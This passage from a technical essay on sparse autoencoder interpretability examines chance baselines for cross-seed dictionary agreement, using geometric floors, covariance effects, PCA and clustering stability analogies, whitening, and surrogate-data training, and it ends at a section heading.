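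If we treat all the cosines as independent, greedy pairing has matched half of the latents by the time the cosine drops to a level that a random pair exceeds with probability $1/m$. For best matches, the corresponding probability was $0.693/m$. The difference between the two levels is tiny in a wide layer. With 32,768 latents in 768 dimensions, one-to-one matching lowers the mean from about 0.148 to no less than about 0.143. With 16 latents in eight dimensions and absolute cosines, the mean is 0.68 for best matches and could be as low as about 0.60 after one-to-one matching. The last latents to be paired can only be matched with those that remain, which lowers the mean considerably in such a small dictionary.

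### How often chance passes the 0.7 threshold

The null baseline for a shared fraction is a false-match rate, the share of random latents that pass the threshold. For best matches at a threshold $\theta$, this is $1-F_d(\theta)^m$ with signed cosines. With absolute cosines, which Jedryszek and Crook use for their 0.7 threshold, the rate is higher:

| Dimensions $d$ | Candidates $m$ | Random latents above 0.7, signed | Random latents above 0.7, absolute |
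|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 25% | 44% |
| 20 | 80 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 128 | 1,024 | about $10^{-17}$ | about $10^{-17}$ |
| 768 | 32,768 | below $10^{-100}$ | below $10^{-100}$ |

These too are original calculations. In the eight-dimensional row, a single random pair has an absolute cosine above 0.7 with probability 0.0358. The probability that all 16 candidates stay below 0.7 is $(1-0.0358)^{16}=0.56$, so 44% of latents have at least one match.

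In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is about 19 times as large as a typical random cosine. Two random dictionaries of 32,768 latents form about a billion pairs, and the probability that any pair reaches 0.7 is below $10^{-100}$. Such chance matches therefore explain none of the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B, where activation vectors have 4,096 entries.

A fixed threshold allows very different rates of false matches in different layers. A threshold of 0.18 would limit false matches to 1% for 32,768 candidates and signed cosines in 768 dimensions, but the threshold would have to be 0.91 for 16 candidates and absolute cosines in eight dimensions.

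### A synthetic test in eight dimensions

Small synthetic experiments are attractive because the true dictionary is known, but they also have the highest geometric floor. Song and colleagues, for example, support their uniqueness argument with a toy experiment in which they drew 16 true directions at random in only eight dimensions and made each data point a combination of three of them. They then trained TopK SAEs and standard ReLU SAEs with 16 latents each, matched the latents one-to-one with the true directions, and averaged the absolute cosines to score each SAE.

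The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63. Song and colleagues conclude that TopK recovers the true dictionary much better, as their theory suggests. The comparison is sound because random directions would score far below 0.97.

A dictionary that had learned nothing could match the standard SAE's score of 0.63, so the score alone doesn't show partial recovery. A random direction in this space has a median best absolute cosine of 0.68 with the 16 true directions, and the one-to-one floor lies somewhere between about 0.60 and 0.68. Without a simulated baseline for this exact score, nobody can tell whether the standard SAE did better than chance, worse or about the same.

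During training, the standard SAE's score peaked at 0.72, above the whole range for the floor, and later fell to 0.63, so it may have learned some of the structure and then lost it. It may also have been at a disadvantage from the start, because the coefficients in the data could be negative and ReLU activations can't.

In the same experiment, Song and colleagues also trained several SAEs from different seeds and compared them with each other. Agreement between runs followed the same trend as agreement with the true directions and ended at similar values. They take this as support for using agreement between runs as a substitute for agreement with the true directions. This is convincing for the TopK SAE, but similar final values are weak evidence for the standard SAE, because random dictionaries of 16 directions would score the same against each other as against 16 random true directions.

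Their larger synthetic experiments have a related problem. In one set, SAEs with 80 latents learned from data with 800 true directions in 20 dimensions. The SAEs scored 0.74 against the true directions and 0.62 against each other. Nearly all of this 0.12 difference could come from the number of candidates, since each latent has 800 possible matches in the first comparison and only 80 in the second. For random directions, the median best absolute cosine is 0.67 with 800 candidates and 0.56 with 80, a difference of 0.11.

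Requiring an absolute cosine above 0.7 wouldn't have prevented chance matches. With 800 true directions in 20 dimensions, about 28% of random latents exceed that threshold with at least one of them.

### When the floor is informative

The geometric floor is most useful when an observed score does not exceed it, because that is strong evidence that the two runs' decoder vectors share nothing the score can detect. This can happen even when an SAE seems well trained. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports decoder similarities within 1.5% of the geometric floor when reconstruction already looked converged.

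The chance baseline also helps in interpreting low scores. In one synthetic test, Choi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on data with 12,288 true directions in 768 dimensions, all equally frequent. The SAEs explained 40% of the variance, and their decoder vectors had a mean cosine of 0.181 with the true directions after one-to-one matching. Random directions would score about 0.14, so this is only slightly above chance. The SAEs' activations also had a mean correlation of only 0.023 with the true coefficients, which confirms that the SAEs had found little.

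The score of 0.181 is above chance. It is an average over more than 12,000 latents, so random variation couldn't produce an excess of 0.04. In a wide layer, almost any common influence on the two dictionaries, however small, will make their agreement statistically significant, so the size of the excess is more informative than its significance.

The same problem occurs with counts of matches above a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues ran a version of their synthetic experiment in which all 3,200 true directions were equally frequent. BatchTopK, an SAE variant that applies the sparsity limit to a whole batch of inputs at once, explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. In 100 dimensions, the probability that random dictionaries of this size would contain even one such pair is below $10^{-15}$. Three matches is therefore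 far above chance, even though the SAE missed 99.9% of the true directions.

Two latents can have a cosine above the floor and still represent different things. Song and colleagues' ratings for the descriptions of matched latents show this at low cosines. The latents come from two SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the 768-dimensional activations of the language model Pythia-160M. For random directions, the median best absolute cosine would be 0.147. The 311 pairs with cosines between 0.113 and 0.195 received an average rating of 2.2 out of 10. Another 975 pairs, with cosines between 0.195 and 0.336, averaged only 3.3, although fewer than one in a thousand random latents would reach that range. The pairs in this second group agree more than random directions do, but most don't seem to have the same meaning.

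The main weakness of the geometric floor is its assumption that every direction is equally likely. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, tested how well random directions describe real dictionaries. They used a different score, cross-talk, which is the interference from other directions when a linear formula reads off a single feature. They divided each dictionary's lowest achievable cross-talk by the theoretical minimum for its size. This ratio was 1.0000 to 1.0005 for random directions and 1.0055 to 1.2018 for the 40 released decoder matrices they examined. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model were much closer to random directions, at 1.0038 to 1.0065.

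This score is computed from one dictionary at a time, so it doesn't measure how much two dictionaries would agree. It does show that independent, uniformly random directions are a poor model of a trained dictionary, and that dictionaries differ most from this model when the network itself has learned something. Agreement above the geometric floor rules out only that model. The floor may also be too low for the layer, because a layer with thousands of dimensions can behave like one with far fewer if its activations vary mainly along a few directions.

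## Agreement forced by the covariance of the data

The geometric floor does not account for the covariance of the data, which biases the decoder vectors of both runs towards the same dominant directions. How much this raises chance agreement depends on how unevenly the variance of the activations is spread across directions.

### Why activations fill their space unevenly

This unevenness is called anisotropy. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review earlier work showing that a transformer's representations tend to lie in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated pieces of text have a high cosine similarity. Researchers have traced this to the training objective, the gradients of rare tokens and the self-attention mechanism itself. Some now see it as a useful form of compression instead of a defect. None of these explanations requires the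 activations to contain sparse features.

Anisotropy has two parts, the mean and the covariance. If the mean activation is far from zero, all activation vectors partly point the same way. An SAE can absorb the mean into its offset $b_{dec}$, so the mean need not affect the dictionary. The covariance describes the variation around the mean. Principal component analysis (PCA) splits this variation into perpendicular directions, called components. The first component is the direction with the largest variance, and each later one has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues.

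These eigenvalues can be very unequal. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, ran PCA on 8,192 tokens in GPT-2 and found that two of the 768 components held 90% of the variance after the third block. A few tokens with extreme activations can produce such a figure, so the calculation is worth repeating without them. The concentration is milder elsewhere. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors a Llama layer adds to the residual stream are concentrated in roughly 500–800 of its 4,096 dimensions.

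### Effective dimension

How much a given covariance raises chance agreement depends on all its eigenvalues, but a single number gives a first impression. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, and draw two independent vectors $x$ and $y$ with mean zero and covariance $S$. Their squared dot product has the mean $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)$, the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Each squared length has the mean $\mathrm{tr}(S)$, the sum of the eigenvalues. The typical squared cosine is therefore roughly $\mathrm{tr}(S^2)/(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2$. For uniformly random directions in $d$ dimensions it was $1/d$, so the matching number of dimensions is

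$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

This is the effective dimension, which physicists call the participation ratio. If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly $k$. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) applies the same formula to a different matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its activations, so the "effective rank" in that paper does not directly measure the covariance.

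Suppose that in a layer with 768 dimensions, one direction holds half of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally. With a total variance of 1, the first eigenvalue is 0.5 and each of the others is $0.5/767$. The sum of squares is

$$0.5^2+767\left(\frac{0.5}{767}\right)^2=0.25+0.0003=0.2503,$$

so the effective dimension is $1/0.2503$, or about 4. The 767 weaker directions contribute almost nothing to the sum. Salfati's figure for GPT-2 implies an even lower value: if two components hold 90% of the variance, their squared shares add up to at least 0.405, and the effective dimension can't exceed 2.5.

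This number should not go straight into the formula for the geometric floor, because the derivation replaced each vector's length with the average length, which works well only when the effective dimension is large. In the example, a vector that lies far out along the dominant direction is much longer than the others, and scaling all vectors to unit length reduces its influence. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore about 0.35 instead of 0.5, which corresponds to about eight equal directions.

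Best matches depend on the largest cosines, which the effective dimension describes even less well. With 32,768 candidates in four or even eight dimensions of equal variance, practically every random direction would have a match above 0.7. For directions drawn with the covariance in the example, about 31% have a match above 0.7, and the median best match is about 0.55. Under the geometric floor for the same layer, practically none did, and the median was 0.147. One dominant direction therefore raises chance agreement far above the geometric floor, but not as much as an effective dimension of 4 would imply.

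The effective dimension is more reliable when many directions carry substantial variance, and one can then estimate it from observed cosines. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* looks for tokens on which one layer partly cancels the previous layer's output, giving the two outputs a negative cosine. To set a cutoff, the study compares the outputs of adjacent layers on *different* tokens. These cosines have a standard deviation of 0.0327, whereas random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give 0.0156. The observed spread corresponds to $1/0.0327^2$, or about 940, equal dimensions. The study's cutoff of −0.1 is therefore about three standard deviations from the average of the mismatched pairs, rather than the more than six expected for random directions.

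### When a few dimensions hold the whole dictionary

Chance agreement is easiest to calculate if the latents of both dictionaries point in uniformly random directions within the same subspace. The formula for the geometric floor then applies with the dimension of the subspace in place of $d$. In 20 dimensions, a random pair has a cosine above 0.7 with probability 0.000206. With 16,384 candidates, each latent has an average of 3.4 such matches, and the probability of at least one is $1-e^{-3.4}$, or about 97%.

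The following shares of random latents pass the threshold under best matching with signed cosines:

| Dimensions of the shared subspace | 1,024 latents | 16,384 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 97% | above 99.9% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 4.6% | 32% |
| 64 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

Crowding alone can produce a shared fraction of 97% at the usual threshold, whatever the nominal width of the layer, but only in a very small subspace. At 64 dimensions, the effect is gone for dictionaries of any size in current use.

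The covariance of the data forces high agreement only if the decoder vectors also lie almost entirely within the 20-dimensional subspace. If every vector has 90% of its squared length in the subspace and the rest scattered over the other dimensions, two vectors need a cosine of about 0.78 within the subspace to reach 0.7 overall. The share of latents that pass the 0.7 threshold then drops from 97% to about 24%.

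A whole dictionary is unlikely to be this confined, because an SAE also has to reconstruct the variation outside the leading directions, but a subset of its latents could be. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that the part of the residual stream (the running state that each layer adds to) that a transformer uses to produce its next token has fewer than 20 effective dimensions on constrained prompts. SAEs trained on a narrow set of prompts would be more prone to crowding than SAEs trained on varied text.

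### Near-perfect agreement without any features

Crowding brings random directions closer together. Independent runs of an optimisation procedure can agree much more closely, finding almost exactly the same direction because the covariance of the data determines it. PCA on Gaussian data is the clearest example.

Suppose we draw two independent samples of 10,000 points each from a 100-dimensional Gaussian whose covariance has one eigenvalue of 10 and 99 of 1. We run PCA on both samples and compare the first components. The data form a single elongated cloud without clusters or sparse features. Shrinking the cloud along its long axis until all variances are equal makes it look the same from every angle.

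Random matrix theory predicts how close each sample's first component comes to the true long axis. With $\lambda$ for the large eigenvalue and $\gamma$ for the number of dimensions divided by the number of points, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the limiting squared cosine as

$$\frac{1-\gamma/(\lambda-1)^2}{1+\gamma/(\lambda-1)}=\frac{1-0.01/81}{1+0.01/9}=0.9988.$$

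The two samples' errors are independent in the 99 remaining dimensions, so they are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between the two first components is therefore about the product of their cosines with the true axis, which is again 0.9988, and this agreement has nothing to do with features.

Now suppose the long axis is replaced by a sparse feature, a direction that is active on one data point in ten, always with strength 10. The Gaussian noise still has variance 1 in all 100 dimensions. The feature contributes a variance of $0.1\times0.9\times10^2=9$, so the largest eigenvalue is again 10, and PCA on two samples again agrees at about 0.999. Because the agreement is the same with or without the sparse feature, it can't show whether the data contains one.

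The other 99 components, by contrast, have equal true eigenvalues, so the covariance doesn't favour any particular set of axes among them, and sampling noise determines which axes PCA returns. A component from one sample typically has a best absolute cosine of about 0.27 with those from the other, which is the geometric floor for 100 candidates in 100 dimensions. (Absolute values are appropriate because the sign of a component is arbitrary.) If all 100 eigenvalues were equal, every component would be at this floor.

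What matters is how far apart the eigenvalues are compared with the sampling error. The classical result is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that depends only on the gaps between the true eigenvalues. If $v_j$ is the $j$-th eigenvector of the true covariance $\Sigma$, and $\hat v_j$ that of the estimated covariance $\hat\Sigma$, then

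$$\sin\angle(\hat v_j,v_j)\le\frac{2\,\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert}{\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\;\lambda_j-\lambda_{j+1})}.$$

The numerator is twice the norm of the error matrix (the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector), and the denominator is the distance to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue. In the example, the gap is 9 and the error norm is roughly 0.35, so the sine is at most about 0.08 and the cosine with the true axis is at least 0.997. When two eigenvalues coincide, the gap is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Tran and Vu (2025) point out in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* that, in practice, the classical theorem gives a useful guarantee only when the gap is about ten times larger than the error, and they extend the theory to smaller gaps.

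A bound on the worst case doesn't say how much agreement to expect. For large samples from a Gaussian distribution with distinct eigenvalues, a standard approximation is

$$\sin^2\angle(\hat v_j,v_j)\approx\frac1n\sum_{k\ne j}\frac{\lambda_j\lambda_k}{(\lambda_j-\lambda_k)^2}.$$

If each of the 100 eigenvalues is 10% smaller than the one before it and each sample has 10,000 points, this formula gives a squared sine of at most about 0.029, so every component agrees between the two samples at about 0.97 or better. A researcher who counted matches above 0.7 would find that the whole dictionary is reproducible. Even directions with tiny variances recur, because the formula depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues.

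Groups of similar eigenvalues produce a third pattern. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) describes cases in which the sample eigenvectors in such a group can't be distinguished individually but still converge to the subspace that the true ones span. Covariance alone can therefore produce some directions that are stable and others that are unstable but lie within a stable subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 SAEs.

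Comparing seeds is a more lenient test than any of these examples, because both SAEs train on the same activations. PCA run twice on the same sample returns exactly the same components, including those that come from sampling noise. Training the second SAE on fresh data from the same distribution would at least remove this source of agreement.

The PCA figure of 0.999 doesn't carry over to SAEs. An SAE's decoder vectors need not be perpendicular and usually outnumber the dimensions, and a ReLU SAE needs two opposite latents to cover both ends of an axis. Experiments are needed to tell whether SAEs trained on Gaussian data agree as well as PCA does. But the PCA example still shows that agreement between runs is not, in general, evidence that they have found features, since both PCA runs agree because their shared objective has one clear optimum.

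### The same argument in clustering

Statisticians met this problem earlier, when they used stability to choose the number of clusters in a dataset. The $k$-means algorithm places $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. Statisticians ran it on several samples and picked the $k$ for which the results changed least. They expected a wrong $k$ to make the algorithm split or merge true clusters arbitrarily, and differently each time.

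Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that if an algorithm always finds the best solution, getting a stable clustering into $k$ clusters does not show that the data contain $k$ clusters. If the objective has a unique minimum on the full distribution, the results from different samples converge to that minimum as the samples grow, so the clustering becomes perfectly stable either way.

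Points spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no clusters, but for any $k$ the best solution is unique and consists of $k$ equal intervals. Large samples will therefore reproduce a division into two, seven or fifty "clusters" equally well.

Instability comes from symmetry in the data. Ben-David and colleagues consider points spread evenly over two intervals of equal weight, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With $k=3$, one interval has to be split, and centres at 2, 13 and 15 are as good as centres at 1, 3 and 14. Different samples lead to different choices, so the result is unstable. If the second interval holds slightly more than half of the points, splitting it becomes the only optimum and the clustering becomes stable, even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

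When the eigenvalues of the covariance are distinct, each PCA component has a unique optimum, up to sign. When some eigenvalues are equal, the corresponding components can be rotated among themselves without changing the objective, so noise determines which ones are found. Agreement therefore shows that the objective has one best solution, which can happen for reasons unrelated to clusters or sparse features.

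*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews the later work and describes important limits of the theorem. In practice, $k$-means often stops at a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve although better ones exist elsewhere. Von Luxburg distinguishes two sources of instability: "jittering", where a single solution shifts slightly from one sample to the next, and "jumping", where different starting points lead to different local optima. The theorem's guarantee of stability assumes there is no jumping, and von Luxburg calls this part of the result an artifact of the idealised setting.

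Jumping can carry information about $k$. In one proven case, the data come from two well-separated Gaussian clusters on a line, and the starting procedure puts at least one centre in each. The algorithm reliably finds both clusters with $k=2$, but with $k=3$ it splits one of them, and either is about equally likely to be split. This instability correctly indicates that there are too many centres. When $k$ is too small, the result can be stable or unstable, depending on the distribution.

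Even with the idealised algorithm, jittering provides some information, because it shrinks at different rates for different $k$. Cluster boundaries jitter more when they cut through dense regions, as they do when $k$ is too large. But Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) constructed examples of stable clusterings whose boundaries run through dense regions. Von Luxburg considers such examples rather artificial and expects them to be rare in practice.

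SAE training resembles the realistic algorithm more than the idealised one. Its objective has many local optima, and two seeds on the same data differ mainly because they end in different ones (jumping). The 2006 theorem therefore shows that agreement would be unsurprising wherever the optimum is easy to reach, but not that SAEs will agree on featureless data. The more encouraging results can't safely be applied to SAEs either. Von Luxburg limits them to cases with about 10 true clusters, rather than 100, and a $k$ of similar size, whereas SAEs have tens of thousands of latents.

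Clustering researchers also needed a null baseline. Instability grows with $k$ even on evenly spread data, so some of them divide the observed instability by the instability on reference data without clusters. Von Luxburg describes this correction but says that in her experience it often makes no difference, and that nobody had thoroughly compared the competing versions.

### Random directions with the covariance of the data

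The cheapest way to account for the covariance is to replace the uniform directions of the geometric floor with directions that have the same spread as the activations. Compute the covariance $S$ from a large sample of activations and split it into eigenvectors $E$ and a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues $D$. Then draw a vector $g$ of independent standard normal values and compute

$$u=\frac{E D^{1/2}g}{\lVert E D^{1/2}g\rVert}.$$

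Repeating this $m$ times for each dictionary gives two sets, which are scored exactly like the trained SAEs. Real activations, centred and scaled to unit length, would be a poor substitute for the Gaussian draws because they may contain the features that the null is meant to exclude.

This null can be too high or too low. It is too high if decoder vectors spread out more than the data do. An SAE may need only a few latents for a dominant direction and thousands for the rest, whereas the random draws weight each direction in proportion to its variance. Averaging the squared cosine over all pairs of decoder vectors, one from each dictionary, gives a quick check. This average would be $1/d$ for uniform directions, and its inverse is an effective dimension for the dictionaries themselves. In a wide dictionary, the truly matched pairs barely affect the average, since they are only $m$ of $m^2$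 pairs.

If the decoder vectors are less concentrated than the data, one can draw the random directions using the decoder vectors' second-moment matrix, $\frac1m\sum_i a_ia_i^\top$, instead of $S$. The null then has roughly the same concentration as the trained dictionaries. But because that concentration is built into the null, comparing the dictionaries with it can't show whether features or variance alone caused the concentration.

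The null is too low wherever training determines a direction more precisely than a random draw would. In the PCA example with one eigenvalue of 10, a hundred random directions with the right covariance have typical best absolute cosines of about 0.3, but the two first components have an absolute cosine of 0.999. This excess doesn't indicate a feature. Reproducing it requires running the full optimisation on artificial data with the same covariance.

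Every control for covariance counts part of the features' effect as chance, because features help create the covariance. If the activations are sums of independent features with directions $a_i$ and coefficients $z_i$, the covariance is $\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(z_i)\,a_ia_i^\top$, so a strong and frequent feature produces a large eigenvalue of its own. Agreement that doesn't exceed a null with this covariance is therefore inconclusive about whether the features are present.

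### Removing the mean and the leading components

A second approach removes the dominant directions before comparing the dictionaries. If $u_1,\dots,u_r$ are the first $r$ principal components, each decoder vector $a$ becomes

$$a'=a-\sum_{k=1}^{r}(u_k\cdot a)\,u_k,$$

scaled back to unit length. The mean of the activations needs similar treatment if the SAE has not absorbed it, because a decoder vector may otherwise point partly along it. In the example where one of 768 directions holds half of the variance, removing that direction leaves 767 equal ones. The effective dimension rises from 4 to 767, and random directions drawn with the remaining covariance return to the geometric floor.

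Real spectra decline more gradually, so the choice of $r$ is partly arbitrary. In Salfati's GPT-2 measurements, 8 components account for about 95% of the variance, 64 for about 99%, and 256 for about 99.9%. Latents that lie almost entirely along the removed components should be counted separately, because little of them remains and rescaling magnifies it.

The same operation, removing the mean and the first component, has given mixed results on a different task. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used averaged hidden states of language models to find corresponding terms in different databases and formal languages. With Gemma-2-9B, the operation raised the score for matching Chinese to English terms from 0.65 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means that the right partner always ranks first. For matching mathematical statements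 in the languages Lean 4 and Metamath, the score fell from 0.21 to 0.15, so the first component was evidently useful there.

For dictionaries, the risk is that a removed component contains a real feature. Salfati's results show that a direction's variance is a poor guide to its importance to the network. When he kept only the 8 leading components in blocks 3–8 of GPT-2, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 47 to 3,441. Even with 256 components it was 145, so the last 0.1% of the variance mattered a lot. In Mistral 7B, the 128 leading components overlapped by only 4% with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output, compared with about 3% for two random subspaces of that size. Agreement outside the leading components is therefore especially interesting, but the results don't show that the leading components can be discarded, because these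 experiments removed only the weak directions.

### Whitening

Whitening rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance. The transformation is

$$\tilde x=D^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. After whitening, the covariance is the identity matrix, so it no longer favours any direction. Gaussian data then look the same from every angle, and the PCA counterexample disappears. Clusters, heavy tails and sparse features survive. For this reason, whitening is a standard first step in independent component analysis, an older method that looks for non-Gaussian directions.

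One can apply whitening before training or only when comparing finished dictionaries. The second option takes little compute, since one only has to multiply every decoder vector by $D^{-1/2}E^\top$, scale it to unit length and recompute the cosines. This stops the leading components from dominating the score, but the SAEs were still trained on unwhitened data, so the covariance may already have determined which directions they found. Training new SAEs on whitened activations is the stronger control.

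*Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Sarawatula and Klindt, 2026) compares ReLU and TopK SAEs trained with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Across the ReLU configurations, whitening raised the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent from 0.76 to 0.81. It lowered the share of variance explained from 0.81 to 0.77, and a score for how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions from 0.98 to 0.95. Both drops are modest, but none of the paper's five metrics measures agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds.

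Their recipe could serve as a null for agreement if it computed the loss in the whitened space. The encoder and decoder already work in that space, but training converts the output back to the original scale before computing the reconstruction error. Errors along high-variance directions therefore still count more, which can pull both runs towards the same components.

Whitening gives directions with almost no variance, which may contain mostly noise, as much weight as the leading components. Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that their SAEs use part of their capacity to represent such noise. They add a small constant to each eigenvalue before dividing, which limits the amplification, but any constant large enough to suppress the noise also leaves the weakest directions with less variance than the others. Low agreement after whitening could therefore mean that the original agreement came from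 the covariance, or that noise now makes the features harder to recover.

### Agreement by principal-component band

The remaining option discards nothing and shows where the agreement comes from. Sort the principal components into bands, for example components 1–10, 11–100 and the rest. Since the components are perpendicular, any cosine between decoder vectors splits exactly into contributions from the bands:

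$$a\cdot b=\sum_{\text{bands }B}\;\sum_{k\in B}(u_k\cdot a)(u_k\cdot b).$$

If two latents each have a coordinate of 0.85 along the first principal component, that component contributes $0.85^2=0.72$ to their cosine similarity. They pass the 0.7 threshold even if the rest of their directions are perpendicular. A match is much harder to explain by a dominant direction when most of the pair's cosine similarity comes from components beyond the hundredth.

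One can also group the latents by the band that holds most of their squared length and report a shared fraction for each group. A single average isn't enough because, in the Gaussian example, the mean best absolute cosine over all 100 components is about 0.28, although one component is at 0.999 and the other 99 are at the floor. *Benchmarking principal component analysis for large-scale single-cell RNA-sequencing* uses this kind of breakdown to compare PCA programs with a reference solution. Several programs are less accurate for higher-numbered components, which have smaller eigenvalues.

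Band boundaries are arbitrary, and many latents will spread across several bands. Each band also needs its own null, because a narrow band has few dimensions and therefore high chance agreement. In a band of ten equally strong components, with thousands of latents, practically every latent would have a chance match above 0.7. High agreement in a late band is not proof of sparse features, since well-separated eigenvalues can make even low-variance components reproducible, as in the Gaussian example with 100 declining eigenvalues.

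## Training dictionaries on shuffled and Gaussian data

A null built from random directions, whatever their covariance, does not account for the agreement that training adds. No known formula gives that added agreement, so the fitted null measures it using SAEs trained on surrogate data.

### The procedure

1. Take the activations that the real SAEs trained on, and estimate whatever the surrogate should keep, such as the mean and the covariance.
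2. Generate as many surrogate vectors as there were real ones and apply the same preprocessing, such as centring and scaling.
3. Train several SAEs on the surrogate data with unchanged settings and different seeds. If the real runs shared their data and data order, the surrogate runs must share theirs.
4. Record the reconstruction error and the average number of active latents per input.
5. Match the surrogate SAEs with each other, using the same rule, threshold and filters as for the real SAEs.
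6. Repeat with a new surrogate dataset to see how much the result depends on a single draw.

Gerasimov and colleagues gave every run the same activations in the same order, so their SAEs differed only in their starting weights. To match this, every surrogate run in the third step would receive the same artificial vectors in the same order. Storing a billion vectors of 768 numbers would take about three terabytes, but a random number generator with a fixed seed can reproduce a Gaussian stream batch by batch.

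The fourth step matters because SAEs trained with the same settings on different data may not be comparable. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* trained SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the covariance of real activations from two vision models, using the same recipe and sparsity penalty as for the real activations. For a SigLIP layer, these SAEs left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for the SAEs trained on real activations, but they used 819 active latents per input instead of 223. For a DINOv2 layer, they left 7.4% unexplained instead of 4.5% and used 376 active latents instead of 76. Gaussian data have no sparse description for the SAE to find, so good reconstruction takes many more latents.

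This difference could make the null too low. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents in their TopK SAEs from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50%. Surrogate SAEs with several times as many active latents might therefore agree less for that reason alone. A second set of surrogate SAEs could be trained with a higher penalty, chosen so that they use as many active latents as the real ones. Their reconstruction will be worse, so neither set is a perfect control. If agreement is clearly higher among the real SAEs than in either surrogate set, the mismatch is unlikely to be the explanation. With TopK SAEs, the number of active latents is the same by design, so the mismatch appears only in the reconstruction error.

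### An early version in factor analysis

Psychologists needed this kind of control decades earlier. Factor analysis explains the correlations between many test scores by a few underlying factors. Each factor has a list of loadings, one per test, which give the strength of its relationship with that test. To decide whether two studies had found the same factor, researchers computed the congruence coefficient of the two lists of loadings $a$ and $b$:

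$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

This is the cosine between them. Rotating a factor solution does not change how well it fits the data, so researchers could rotate two solutions towards each other before comparing them, which makes it much easier for the solutions to agree by chance.

In 1970, John Nesselroade and Paul Baltes published a study of factor matching based on random data. Bruce Korth and Ledyard Tucker published simulations of the congruence coefficients that arise by chance in 1975. Their 1979 *Erratum for the Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* defines the matching transformations as those that make the two solutions as similar as possible.

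This freedom calls for a baseline because it raises the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each study extracts $k$ factors from $p$ tests, so that its loadings span a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $p$-dimensional space. If researchers may combine the factors in any way, the best possible congruences are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. For random subspaces, the mean squared cosine is $k/p$, compared with $1/p$ for two random vectors. With four factors and ten tests, a typical congruence is therefore about 0.63 after matching and 0.32 before. With six factors and ten tests, the two subspaces share at least two dimensions, because $6+6-10=2$, so at least two of the six matched pairs have a congruence of exactly 1, even if both studies analysed pure noise.

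These early simulations covered only studies with no factors in common. They could show whether a congruence was above chance, but not how much the coefficient varies from sample to sample when the true factors are partly similar.

Comparing subspaces involves this freedom, but matching SAE latents doesn't, since matching reorders the directions without mixing them. Gerasimov and colleagues took the $r$ leading directions spanned by one run's unstable latents and computed the share of the squared length of another run's unstable latents that lies in that subspace. This share was close to what each run's own leading directions captured, which supports their claim of a common subspace. But a random subspace captures $r/768$ on average in GPT-2, or half when $r$ is 384, and a subspace that follows the covariance of the activations would probably capture more. The overlap should be compared with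 those levels instead of with zero.

### What to keep and what to destroy

The psychologists' random data correspond to the simplest surrogate for activations, Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. Other surrogates keep more of the real data:

| Surrogate | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of dimensions, total variance | Everything else |
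| Gaussian with the real mean and covariance | Mean, variance in every direction | Sparse features, clusters, extreme tokens |
| Each coordinate shuffled across samples | The values that occur in each coordinate | All dependence between coordinates, including correlations |
| Each principal component shuffled across samples | Mean, covariance, the values that occur along each component | All other dependence between components |
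| Activations of a random network | Input text, network architecture | Everything the network learned |

A surrogate that keeps more of the real data's structure rules out more alternative explanations. But it may also keep some of the features, and real features could then fail to exceed the null. Running several surrogates is therefore more informative, because it shows which one produces as much agreement as SAEs trained on the real data.

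### Why isotropic Gaussian data have no preferred dictionary

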